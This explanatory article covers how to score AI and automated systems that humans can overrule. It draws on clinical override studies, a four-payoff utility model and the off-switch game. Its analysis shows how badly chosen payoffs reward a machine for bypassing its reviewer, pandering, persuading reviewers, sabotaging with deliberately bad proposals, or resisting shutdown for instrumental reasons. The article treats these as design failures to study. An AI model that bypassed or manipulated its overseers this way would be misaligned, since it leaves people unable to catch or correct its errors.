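# Scoring autonomous systems that a human can overrule: rewards for correct decisions, penalties for wrongful rejection

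## Machines that a person can overrule, and the four outcomes to be scored

Many automated systems make decisions that a person can overrule. Hospital software proposes a drug dose and a nurse may refuse it; a program that writes code asks before it deletes a file. Whoever builds or trains such a system has to decide how to score it when the person refuses a decision and when the person lets it through. The scores are meant to make the machine decide well while leaving the person able to stop it when it decides badly. The question of how to divide control is much older than current AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea vehicles.

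### A dose that a nurse may refuse

Insulin lowers blood glucose, so too little leaves an intensive care patient's glucose high and too much can push it dangerously low. Dubois, Van Herpe and colleagues (2017), in *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients*, tested a program called LOGIC-Insulin in a randomised trial of 1,550 patients in three Belgian and Dutch hospitals. The program proposed an insulin dose and a time for the next blood test. The nurse had to confirm each proposal and could overrule it. Patients in the software group spent a median 67% of the time in the target glucose range, against 47% for patients whose nurses decided alone, and dangerously low glucose was about as rare in both groups.

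An *override* here means any human act that stops or replaces a machine's decision, such as a nurse setting a different dose. Nurses made 240 small overrides and 147 large ones (a change of at least one unit of insulin per hour), together less than 2% of the glucose measurements. Dubois and colleagues count only 14 of the large overrides as justified. Those 14 look like *rightful rejections* (overrides of a wrong decision), and the other 133 look like *wrongful rejections* (overrides of a correct decision).

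The numbers show only what the overrides look like, because the trial report doesn't say how anyone judged them. A *correct decision* is one that serves the people concerned better if it is carried out than if it is not. In this ward, not carrying out the software's decision meant giving the nurse's dose instead. Nobody saw what the software's dose would have done to the same patient in the same hour. That missing result is the *unobserved alternative*, and it makes every override outside the laboratory difficult to score.

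### Approving, interrupting, and waiting for the machine to ask

The insulin software uses the simplest arrangement, in which a person reviews each output before anything is done with it. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, calls this human oversight. The machine produces an output, and the person accepts it or substitutes their own. A slow reviewer delays the decision, but it can't take effect until they respond.

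A person can also watch a machine at work and interrupt it. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use the common label "human-on-the-loop" for a supervisor who steps in only when necessary. At the highest level of autonomy in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), the user has only activity logs and an emergency off switch. The machine proceeds unless the person interrupts, so the interruption must come before any action that can't be undone, such as sending an email. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the need for approval, which is set by the design, as separate from the possibility of undoing an action, which depends on the action itself.

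In another arrangement, the machine chooses when to ask the person. The survey by Punzi and colleagues covers a large family of such systems, in which a further component assigns each case to either the machine or the person. Submitting a decision and abiding by the person's answer is called *deference*, while acting in a way that leaves the person no chance to override is called a *bypass*. An arrangement where the machine chooses when to ask is the most sensitive to scoring, because the payoffs affect how often the person gets a say.

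Real products mix the three. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes Claude Code, a programming agent whose users could approve each action, interrupt the work midway, or answer when the agent stopped with a question. Newer users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, but experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns against 5%. Approving every action is no longer the default on most individual and team subscriptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that an automated check now reviews actions in the user's place. It also reports that the same users who had approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission had rejected 39% of its plans. A raw count of overrides is therefore a poor measure of how often a machine is right, because it depends heavily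 on what the machine asks about.

### The four outcomes

A decision is either correct or wrong, and a person either accepts or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes. Counting all four requires knowing which decisions were correct. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed each of 68 clinicians, most of them nurses, 21 fictional patients with an AI recommendation for each. They knew which recommendations were wrong because they had planted the errors. The counts below come from their pilot study.

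| | The person lets it through | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The decision is correct** | Rightful acceptance: 568 | Wrongful rejection: 112 |
| **The decision is wrong** | Wrongful acceptance: 374 | Rightful rejection: 374 |

The clinicians rejected about one correct recommendation in six and accepted half of the wrong ones. The rejection counts in the right-hand column are slightly too high because Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Someone who runs out of time has not judged the recommendation, but the table only has columns for acceptance and rejection.

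Some cases in practice also do not fit neatly into the table. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers an AI adviser in African primary care clinics, where evaluators found 115 responses with potentially harmful recommendations. Clinicians appeared to follow the harmful advice fully in 25 cases, partly in 42 and not at all in 48. Partly following bad advice could be a wrongful acceptance or a rightful rejection, depending on which part the clinician followed. A bypass has no cell in the table either, because the person never had the chance to accept or reject.

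### From outcomes to numbers

A *utility function* is a rule that gives every outcome a number, and the machine is assumed to maximise the expected value of that number. A *reward* is a number given to a learning system during training that shapes its behaviour. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) assigns utility to a whole course of events and reward to each step, with the rewards adding up along the way. For the insulin software, a sensible utility function would rate the patient's whole stay. If a designer instead gave one point per confirmed dose, the program could raise its total by proposing doses more often.

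The machine rarely knows which outcome it will get, so it works with *expected value*: multiply each outcome's number by its probability and add the results. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) offers a payoff scheme small enough to work through. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, an agent earns 1 for success and −1 for failure. Giving up earns 0, and handing over to an expert costs 0.05. (There is also a small charge per step, which can be ignored if both routes take equally long.)

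Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of success alone and the expert would raise it to 90%. Carrying on is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. Handing over is worth 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.75, so the agent should hand over. If the expert would raise the chance only to 82%, handing over is worth 0.82 − 0.18 − 0.05 = 0.59, and the agent should carry on. This scheme does not score wrongful rejection separately. It deducts the same 0.05 for a takeover whether the agent was about to succeed or fail.

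### What "correct" can mean

All of this assumes that someone can tell which row of the table a decision belongs in. They could judge by at least three standards: the result, the information available at the time, and the preferences of the person affected. The same dose can belong in different rows depending on the standard.

*Glucose control in intensive care* (Amrein, Kachel and colleagues, 2014) followed 40 patients on another insulin-dosing system. Nurses overrode 59 of its 3,285 proposals. In one case, a nurse accepted a proposal to continue insulin at 6.4 units per hour and test again after four hours. The patient's glucose was 6.5 mmol/L and had mostly stayed within the target range of 4.4 to 8.3 for three days. The nurse felt uneasy and tested after 90 minutes. Glucose had fallen to 4.5, but the nurse did not enter the reading into the system, and the pump kept running at the same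 rate. At the four-hour mark, glucose was 2.1, a severe low.

The proposal was wrong if judged by its result, and the nurse's consent was a wrongful acceptance. The dose is much easier to defend if judged by the information the system had when it made the proposal, because the patient was stable and in range on a rate that had been working. That verdict is still open to dispute, as Amrein and colleagues blame mainly the four-hour gap. If the proposal is judged by preferences, the verdict depends on the patient. Someone who would gladly accept extra blood tests for a smaller risk of a severe low would have wanted a shorter gap from the start. If glucose had instead levelled off at 5, the result and the information at the time would both favour the proposal, but this patient's preferences would still count against it.

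The case also shows that we need to specify who has "the information available", because the nurse had the reading of 4.5 and the system did not. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the general point that a machine that knows perfectly what a person wants can still choose something the person knows to be disastrous, if it lacks a fact the person has.

Theoretical work mostly adopts the preference standard. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) measures a robot's performance by its value to an owner who knows her own preferences when the robot does not. This simplifies the mathematics, but it limits wrongful rejection to cases where the person makes a mistake, either by failing to act on her own preferences or by misunderstanding what the machine is about to do.

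Clinical researchers more often ask experts what a competent person should have done. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviews 23 studies of clinicians who overrode medication warnings. The share of overrides that raters found appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Raters within a study agreed closely with one another, but two pharmacists who apply the same guideline will agree whether or not it identifies what was best for the patient.

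Sometimes nobody knows the best decision. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, studied drug doses for sepsis, where the ideal dose for a given patient is unknown. They therefore labelled AI recommendations "unsafe" if the doses were extreme and "safe" otherwise. In a simulated ward, physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 29% should not be read as the rate of wrongful rejection, since a safe dose can still be worse than the one the physician had in mind.

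### Who pays for a wrongful rejection

Even with the rows settled, "penalise wrongful rejection" is ambiguous. The penalty could reduce the machine's score, the reviewer's score, or a score they share. Each option creates different incentives for different parties, and the 112 wrongful rejections in the study by Choudhury and colleagues are a convenient test case for comparing them.

If the penalty falls on the machine, it loses points in the 112 cases where its recommendation was right but was rejected. It can reduce those losses honestly by making its reasons easier to check. It can also reduce them by recommending whatever reviewers expect to see, arguing more forcefully than the evidence warrants, or not asking for review. Which of these scores best depends on the other rewards and penalties, but this penalty alone does not favour the honest method.

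A joint score, like the ALFWorld scheme, counts the final outcome regardless of whether the machine or the person produced it. In the clinicians' study, the recommendations were by design right only 48% of the time, and the clinicians accepted a correct one or refused a wrong one in 942 of 1,428 cases, or 66%. A machine rewarded on the joint score gains when a person catches its error, so it has an incentive to help the person tell good recommendations from bad. But a better machine with worse reviewers could also score 66%, so the total doesn't show which of the two needs correcting. If the reviewers are poor enough, the machine can raise the joint score by leaving them out.

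The clinicians played under the remaining version. They gained 10 points for accepting a correct recommendation or rejecting a wrong one, and lost 10 for doing the opposite. Because the gains and losses are equal, the best policy is to accept any recommendation that is more likely right than wrong. If only wrongful rejection were penalised, the best policy would be to accept everything, including all 748 wrong recommendations. Outside experiments, reviewers face blame instead of points, and this can encourage them to reject more. Chiodo and colleagues warn that a reviewer can become a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a faulty system. A nurse who expects to be blamed has good reason to refuse any dose she cannot verify.

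### Why a machine would resist an override at all

A machine can have a motive to prevent overrides even when its designer attaches no penalty to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit the argument to Omohundro, who pointed out in 2008 that staying in operation is a useful step towards almost any goal. The motive doesn't require a survival instinct. Suppose a machine with a fixed goal is certain that its planned action is worth 10 points, and a person allows such actions nine times in ten. If a stopped action is worth 0, waiting for permission is worth 9 points on average, while bypassing the person is worth 10. Any chance of refusal makes bypassing worth more than waiting.

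In 2015, Soares and colleagues looked for an addition to a utility function that would make an agent allow its own shutdown and leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged. They wanted *corrigibility*, a disposition to accept correction or shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people who give it. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result from this work was an indifferent agent, with no preference between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. *The Off-Switch Game* drops the assumption that the machine knows what its action is worth, so a person's refusal becomes evidence that the action was bad.

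## How the payoff for each outcome changes what the machine does

The strength of a machine's incentive to avoid overrides depends on the four payoffs its designer chooses. A short calculation shows exactly how. Its payoffs and rates are hypothetical, so only the algebra applies to real systems.

### A score with four payoffs

Suppose the machine earns *a* when a correct decision goes through and loses *b* when a wrong one does. It loses *c* for a wrongful rejection and earns *d* for a rightful one. The machine is right with probability *p*. The person rejects correct decisions at rate α and wrong ones at rate δ, so a perfect reviewer would have α = 0 and δ = 1.

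If the machine bypasses the person, only its own accuracy matters:

value of bypass = *pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*

If it defers, each kind of decision splits into an accepted part and a rejected part:

value of deference = *p*[(1 − α)*a* − α*c*] + (1 − *p*)[δ*d* − (1 − δ)*b*]

Subtracting one from the other cancels most of the terms. Deference beats bypass exactly when

(1 − *p*)δ(*b* + *d*) > *p*α(*a* + *c*)

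The left side is the benefit of having a reviewer, which is the chance that the machine is wrong and the person catches the error, multiplied by how much catching it raises the score. The right side is the loss from having a reviewer, which is the chance that the machine is right and the person refuses anyway, multiplied by how much the refusal lowers the score.

Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time, and its reviewer rejects 10% of its correct decisions and 80% of its wrong ones. The machine earns *a* = 1 for each correct decision that goes through, loses *b* = 5 for each wrong one that goes through, and gets *d* = 0 when the reviewer rejects a wrong one. Over 100 decisions, a machine that bypasses the reviewer earns 90 and loses 50, which averages 0.40 per decision. If it defers, 81 correct decisions and 2 wrong ones go through. With no penalty for wrongful rejection (*c* = 0), it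 earns 81 − 10 = 71, or 0.71 per decision, so it should defer.

When *c* = 4, the nine wrongful rejections subtract 36 points, the payoff for deference falls to 0.35, and bypass scores higher. Only the penalty has changed; the machine's accuracy, the reviewer's performance, and the harm from a wrong decision are the same as before. Bypass overtakes deference when *c* is about 3.4, because nine penalties of that size cancel the 31-point advantage deference has without them.

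The reviewer's rejections also have to carry some information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the person's choice has nothing to do with the value of the action, asking never beats the better of acting and switching off. The same holds here when α = δ and there are no extra payoffs for rejection. A person who refuses 30% of everything leaves the machine with 70% of what it would get from acting alone. If that value is positive, the machine should act, and if it is negative, it should do nothing. (The machine's uncertainty about what the person wants, their main reason for deference, enters this score only through *p*.)

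### Acting, asking or keeping quiet

Most machines can also propose nothing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Horvitz assigned a utility to each of four outcomes (the program acts or doesn't, and the user wanted the service or didn't) and derived the probability above which acting has the higher expected utility.

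The same method works on the four-payoff score. Let proposing nothing be worth 0, keep the reviewer's two rates fixed, and let the machine's confidence vary from case to case. These are the confidence levels at which each choice scores best:

| Penalty *c* | Proposes nothing | Asks | Acts without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 53% | 53% to 98% | above 98% |
| 4 | below 67% | 67% to 89% | above 89% |
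| 7 | below 83% | never | above 83% |

The penalty shrinks the range in which asking is worthwhile from both ends. Only a machine that asks can be wrongly rejected, so the penalty lowers the expected payoff of asking. At *c* = 7 the machine never asks and either keeps quiet or goes ahead alone.

A low bypass threshold is dangerous because the confidence in the table is the machine's own estimate. At *c* = 4, a machine that estimates a 90% chance that it is right will bypass the reviewer. If the true chance is 80%, bypassing is worth −0.20, while deferring is worth 0.20. At *c* = 0, the same overconfidence does no harm, because 90% is well within the range where the machine defers.

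Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) treat the problem more generally in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of systems that offer help without being told to. In the one-step case, the best choice can change only at a probability where two options have equal expected utility, as in the table. They also warn that a fixed threshold can go wrong if the proposals differ in quality or risk. Silence is usually worth more than 0, since a machine that waits can learn more and step in later, so asking or acting needs a higher expected utility to be the best choice.

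### Counting the same loss twice

In the condition for deference, *c* appears only in the sum *a* + *c*. Even without a penalty, a wrongful rejection leaves the machine with nothing instead of the reward *a*. If the designer adds a penalty of 1 because the person lost a decision worth 1, the score counts the same loss twice. In the example, this lowers the confidence at which the machine bypasses the reviewer from 98% to 95%.

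Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, found a closely related mistake in a published dataset of German loan applicants. Its cost table assigned a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the two correct decisions. The 1 represented missed profit, but refusing any applicant leaves the bank's cash unchanged, so both kinds of refusal should have the same entry. Elkan checked the table against the bank's accounts. Four customers who borrow and repay leave the bank 8 better off than four customers who each fall under a different one of the table's four outcomes, but the difference according to the table is 6.

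Under his rule, costs can be measured from any baseline as long as it stays the same throughout, and he recommends using the situation just before the decision. With that baseline, a wrongful rejection scores 0 unless the rejection itself leaves someone worse off than before.

A wrongful rejection sometimes causes a loss beyond the missed reward. In Elkan's example of credit card payments, the bank earns 2% on a legitimate payment that it approves, and refusing one costs it $20 because the customer is annoyed. If the bank refuses a legitimate $100 payment, it misses out on $2 and separately loses the $20. A score with a reward of *a* = 2 and a penalty of *c* = 20 is therefore sound here, even though the penalty is ten times the reward.

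Harm from delay is another plausible reason for a penalty. A patient who goes four hours without the right antibiotic may be sicker than when the machine proposed it, and that harm belongs in the score. But the patient gets just as sick if the machine never proposes the drug, so the penalty must also apply when the machine stays silent. Otherwise, the machine can avoid the penalty by proposing less. If a penalty of 4 also applies to silence whenever there was a correct decision to propose, the machine in the example makes proposals at 18% confidence or higher, instead of 67%.

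The bypass threshold stays at 89%, which is uncomfortable but consistent. If the harm really is that large, this reviewer's refusals of high-confidence proposals do patients more harm than good. A quick second opinion on refused proposals would reduce that harm, which would justify lowering *c*.

The machine already has an incentive to explain its decisions well, so encouraging better explanations is a weaker reason for adding a penalty. Without a penalty (*c* = 0), an explanation that cuts the rate of wrongful rejection from 10% to 5% raises the machine's score by 0.045. At *c* = 4, it raises the score by 0.225. The penalty multiplies this gain by five, but it does the same for anything else that lowers α, including tricks that make the reviewer less careful.

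### Proposals chosen because they will be accepted

A machine that chooses what to propose can avoid rejection by *pandering*, which means recommending what the reviewer is likely to accept instead of what is best. Suppose it has two proposals for the same problem. X is right 95% of the time but looks unfamiliar, and reviewers wrongly reject it in 20% of the cases where it is right. Y is right only 80% of the time but looks familiar, and reviewers wrongly reject it in 5% of the cases where it is right. Reviewers catch half of the wrong proposals of each kind. Let *a* = *b* = 1 and *d* = 0.

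With no penalty, X scores 0.735 and Y scores 0.66. With a penalty of *c* = 1, X drops to 0.545 and Y to 0.62. The machine should therefore switch from proposing X to proposing Y when *c* rises above 0.5.

The change does not benefit the people affected. Correct decisions go through in 76% of cases with either proposal (0.95 × 0.80 = 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76), but wrong decisions go through in 2.5% of cases with X and 10% with Y. The penalty has quadrupled the harmful decisions, and the only improvement is fewer wrongful rejections.

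Elkan's advice about baselines matters more here than it did for bypass. Suppose a designer avoids double counting by scoring a correct decision 0 if it goes through and −1 if the person rejects it. The sum *a* + *c* is still 1, so the choice between asking and bypassing is unaffected. But X now scores −0.215 and Y −0.14, so Y again scores higher. Proposing nothing scores 0 and beats both, because the machine receives only penalties and gets no credit for finding a problem it can solve.

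Pandering can arise without any penalty. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows the value of two projects and a decision-maker who can accept the recommended one or choose a fallback. The adviser and decision-maker agree on which project is better. Their only conflict is over the fallback, which has value for the decision-maker but earns the adviser nothing.

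In Che and colleagues' example, project one is worth 1 or 7 and project two is worth 4 or 6, with equal chances. If the adviser always recommended the better project, project one would be worth 7 when recommended, and project two would be worth 5 on average. A decision-maker whose fallback is worth slightly more than 5 would therefore refuse project two every time. In the equilibrium they describe, she always accepts project one and accepts project two a quarter of the time.

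The adviser recommends whichever project has the higher value multiplied by its chance of acceptance. When the projects are worth 1 and 4, those products are equal (1 × 1 and ¼ × 4), and the adviser sometimes recommends the project worth 1. With a fallback worth 5.25, the person's expected payoff is about 5.7. She would get 6 by letting the adviser choose without asking her. In this model, a person can be better off giving up the veto, but only because the adviser shares her ranking of the projects.

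Another remedy is to reward the adviser with the value of the project minus the value of her fallback. This would remove the conflict and raise her expected payoff to about 6.3. For an overridable machine, this means measuring *a* and *b* against what happens if the decision isn't carried out. A dosing program, for example, should be scored on how much better its dose is than the nurse's, though this is hard to measure because the outcome of the dose not given is unobserved.

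Scoring a machine by its acceptance rate causes the same problem as the penalty. Reviewers accept X 78.5% of the time and Y 86% of the time, so a machine rewarded for each acceptance would choose Y. Tang and colleagues make a similar objection to using visible acceptance as a reward: it favours moments when people readily say yes and can overlook others who would have benefited. The data won't correct this, because they don't show whether help was needed when the machine stayed silent.

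### Extra pay for acting alone

Reviewers' time is expensive, so a designer may want to give the machine a bonus, *m*, for work that it finishes without asking or being stopped. This bonus is added to the value of bypass. In the first example, with *c* = 0, deference was worth 0.31 more than bypass. Any bonus above 0.31 therefore makes the machine bypass a reviewer who catches 80% of its errors, even though a correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores −5.

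Penalizing the machine for each question it asks has the same effect on its choice between asking and bypassing. *Calibration Is Not Control* sets the deduction at 0.10 per check on two sets of questions, GSM8K (school mathematics) and HotpotQA (questions that draw on several texts), where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 0.5. A check then improves the expected score only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 6.7 percentage points. On ALFWorld, which has a smaller deduction per check and a heavier penalty for failure, the threshold is 2.5 percentage points. Such deductions are defensible if they match the actual demand on the reviewer's attention.

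A premium given whenever nobody stops the machine also rewards wrong decisions that the reviewer misses. If the premium is 1, it reduces the net penalty for such a decision from 5 to 4. This weakens the machine's incentive to avoid errors, but only errors that people don't notice.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) tested a comparable premium on 180 people, who classified distorted images and could either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer, however they reached it. Another earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus a 3-pence bonus if they had worked it out themselves. A third group also earned 3 pence, but their bonus was 6 pence and was available only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

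The targeted bonus reduced overreliance on the AI and improved results. The flat bonus led participants to pursue the bonus at the expense of performance. They could earn it even when their answer matched the AI's, so it did not depend on whether working alone had improved anything. A flat bonus for a machine's autonomy has the same defect, because the machine receives it whether or not acting alone improves the result.

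### Extra pay for being rightly stopped

If penalties for wrongful rejection discourage the machine from asking, a reward for rightful rejection, *d*, might offset that effect. A larger *d* makes the condition for deference easier to meet. With *c* = 4, a *d* just above 0.625 is enough to make the machine defer again.

However, the machine can guarantee a rightful rejection, and so earn *d*, by making a proposal so bad that any reviewer will refuse it. At *c* = 4, an honest proposal is worth 0.35 + 0.08*d*, so the deliberately bad one is worth more once *d* exceeds about 0.38. Any reward large enough to restore deference therefore also makes sabotage score higher than honest work.

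The reward must be bigger for the machine to gain from subtler errors, because reviewers would miss some, and the machine would lose 5 for each. If reviewers catch 80% of them and *c* = 0, deliberate errors score higher on average than honest proposals once *d* is above about 2.4. But the machine doesn't have to be subtle, and if it can add proposals to its ordinary work, it gains by adding obviously bad ones whenever *d* is positive.

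Elkan's credit card example includes a $20 benefit for refusing a fraudulent payment, because the refusal may prevent further fraud. This is harmless in his setting because the bank doesn't commit the frauds it refuses. It also makes sense to reward a human reviewer for catching errors they had no part in making. But the party that writes the proposals should get nothing for those that are rightly refused, beyond avoiding the loss *b*.

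### The payoffs of the person who decides

People who accept or reject a machine's decisions have payoffs too, and researchers often describe these with *signal detection theory*. The theory began as an account of how an observer tells a faint signal from noise, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to people who watch AI systems for signs of trouble. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well the observer can tell signal from noise, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the observer demands before reporting a signal.

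In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) also assign payoffs to the decisions of people who work with warning systems. In their example, the person earns 10 for accepting a genuine signal and 10 for rejecting noise, loses 10 for accepting noise, and loses 20 for rejecting a genuine signal. The person's best criterion depends on the ratio of two differences between payoffs. In the notation of the four-payoff score, this ratio is (*b* + *d*)/(*a* + *c*), which also governs the machine's choice between deference and bypass.

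With these payoffs the ratio is 20/30, and the reviewer should accept any signal with more than a 40% chance of being genuine. If the penalty for rejecting a genuine signal were 10, the same as for the other error, the threshold would be 50%. Under the heavier penalty, the reviewer should therefore accept some signals that are probably false. That makes sense for a fire alarm, but much less sense for a program's request to delete files.

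If the machine and the reviewer have the same payoffs, the machine needs odds δ/α times as high to bypass the reviewer as the reviewer would need to accept the decision with no other evidence. In the first example, with *c* = 0, the reviewer should accept at odds of 5 to 1, or 83%. The reviewer is eight times as likely to reject a wrong decision as a correct one, so the machine should bypass only at 40 to 1, or 98%. The machine would need even higher odds if the reviewer were better at telling wrong decisions from correct ones.

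Douer and Meyer also show that a wrongful rejection can be a good decision. In their example, the system reports a signal, and that report alone would make a signal 72% likely. The person's own observation points strongly to noise. Together, the two put the chance of a signal at 8%, so rejecting has an expected value of 7.6 and accepting has one of −8.4. The person rejects, the signal turns out to be genuine, and the loss is 20. By Douer and Meyer's measure, the choice was still fully reasonable. Penalizing the machine would not help here either, because it classified the case correctly.

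The person's payoffs also depend on effort. In the model of Holstein and colleagues, working out an answer takes effort that accepting advice doesn't. If a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one loses nothing, and the participant would give up 1 penny to avoid the effort of thinking, then the participant does better by accepting the AI's answer even when it is up to about 17 percentage points less likely to be right than their own. The reviewer's α and δ therefore depend partly on the reviewer's own pay, and a designer who changes that pay also changes the machine's incentives.

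### Five ways to have fewer correct decisions rejected

The table gives hypothetical effects for five ways a machine could respond to a penalty on wrongful rejection, starting from the first example (*a* = 1, *b* = 5, *d* = 0).

| What the machine does | *p* | α | δ | Score at *c* = 0 | Score at *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks as before | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.710 | 0.350 |
| Becomes more accurate | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.805 | 0.425 |
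| Explains more clearly | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.782 | 0.710 |
| Persuades | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.632 | 0.560 |
| Panders | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.584 | 0.520 |
| Bypasses the reviewer | 0.90 | – | – | 0.400 | 0.400 |

If *a* and *b* measure real benefits and harms, and a rejection itself does no harm, the column for *c* = 0 also shows the net benefit to the people affected. For them, accuracy and explanation are better than asking as before, and the other three are worse. At *c* = 4, all five raise the machine's score, and persuasion and pandering each raise it more than accuracy does.

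The penalty makes accuracy less valuable because a more accurate machine makes more correct decisions that the reviewer can reject. If α stays at 10%, five extra points of accuracy raise wrongful rejections from 9 to 9.5 per hundred proposals. Those five points are worth 0.095 without the penalty and 0.075 with it. Greater accuracy reduces wrongful rejections only if reviewers notice the improvement and become more willing to accept the machine's decisions.

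Persuading a reviewer to resist the machine less does not worsen the result when the machine is accurate and the penalty for a wrong decision is small. If that penalty were 1 instead of 5, the persuaded reviewer would produce a better result than the careful one, 0.832 against 0.790. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes a similar point about accuracy, comparing advice from an AI with a scheme in which a person and the AI answer independently and another person breaks ties. By its formulas, if people are right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, tie-breaking gives 87% accuracy and accepting all of the AI's advice gives 90%.

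A machine may have reason to bypass a poor enough reviewer even without a penalty for wrongful rejection. If the reviewer rejects half of the correct decisions and 40% of the wrong ones, the machine in the example should act alone even at *c* = 0. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) concludes more generally that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control from that person. A penalty can also lead a machine to influence the people around it. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) discusses an agent that loses points when its results are uncertain, which gives it an incentive to press people to behave more predictably, possibly to a degree incompatible with their freedom or dignity.

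A fixed penalty for bypassing the reviewer won't deter the machine when enough is at stake, so Tang and colleagues treat permission as a hard constraint. Actions without verified permission are not among the machine's options, however high they would score. This removes the last row of the table and leaves the rest. At *c* = 4, a machine that cannot bypass its reviewer still gains by persuading the reviewer or pandering to them.

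Explanation and persuasion are hard to tell apart from the outside because both cut wrongful rejections from 10% to 2% in the table. Signal detection theory can distinguish them. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses it to separate changes in people's sensitivity from changes in the threshold at which they accept evidence. In the standard version of the theory, the clearer explanation raises the reviewer's sensitivity from 2.1 to 2.9, while persuasion leaves it at about 2.1 and only lowers the threshold for saying yes. To calculate sensitivity, a designer must know how often reviewers catch wrong decisions, which a log of wrongful rejections doesn't show.

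## Game theory: when a machine gains by letting a person decide

A designer who uses the four-payoff score has to know in advance what a correct decision is worth and how much harm a wrong one does. The designer can instead score the machine by how much the person benefits, while leaving it uncertain how much she would benefit from any particular action. The machine can then learn about that benefit from her response to a proposal, so it can gain by asking even if nobody rewards it for asking.

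### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this idea in a game with one person, one machine and one action that the machine could take. The action is worth *U* to the person, and *U* is negative if it would harm her. She knows *U*, but the machine has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The machine moves first. It can act immediately, which bypasses her. It can propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it or switch the machine off. It can also switch itself off. Both players receive the same payoff:

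| The machine's move | She presses the switch | She doesn't press it |
|---|---|---|
| Acts immediately | *U* | *U* |
| Proposes and waits | 0 | *U* |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

In the notation of the four-payoff score, *c* and *d* are both 0.

Let π(*U*) be the probability that she allows an action worth *U*, and let E[ ] stand for an average over the machine's distribution. Waiting is worth E[π(*U*)*U*]. A machine that doesn't ask would act if E[*U*] is positive and switch itself off if it is negative, which is worth max(E[*U*], 0). The incentive to wait is the difference:

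Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

A rational person allows every action that would benefit her and stops every action that would harm her. Waiting for her decision yields *U* when *U* is positive and 0 when it is negative. Acting immediately yields *U* in both cases and switching off yields 0 in both, so neither can do better than waiting. Therefore, with a rational person, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks that benefit and harm are both possible (Theorem 1).

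Suppose the machine's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ = 2. The action looks good on average but has a 31% chance of doing harm. Acting immediately is worth 1, while waiting is worth about 1.40, so Δ is about 0.40. With σ = 0.5, the chance of harm is about 2% and Δ falls to about 0.004, so waiting is still better, but only slightly.

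A machine that is certain of *U* has nothing to learn by asking. If *U* is positive, Δ is −(1 − π(*U*))*U*, the benefit lost when she wrongly presses the switch. If *U* is negative, Δ is −π(*U*)|*U*|, the harm done when she wrongly allows the action. In both cases Δ is 0 if she never errs and negative otherwise, so the machine can lose by asking her but cannot gain.

### A person who makes mistakes

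Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a fallible person with the formula

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β))

where β measures how erratic she is. As β approaches 0 she becomes rational, and as it grows her choices come closer to a coin toss. With β = 1, she allows 95% of actions worth 3, 73% of those worth 1, and 27% of those worth −1. Her mistakes are most common when little is at stake.

If the machine's beliefs are normally distributed, Theorem 2 splits its incentive to wait into a gain and a loss:

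Δ = σ²E[π′(*U*)] − |μ|Pr(*C*)

Here σ² is the variance of the machine's beliefs, and |μ| is the absolute value of their mean. The slope π′(*U*) is the rate at which her probability of approval rises as the action becomes more valuable. Its average, E[π′(*U*)], roughly measures how closely her decisions follow her interests. Pr(*C*) is the probability of a correction, *C*, in which she does the opposite of what the machine would have done alone. She corrects the machine by pressing the switch if μ is positive, or by letting it act if μ is negative, when it would otherwise have switched itself off.

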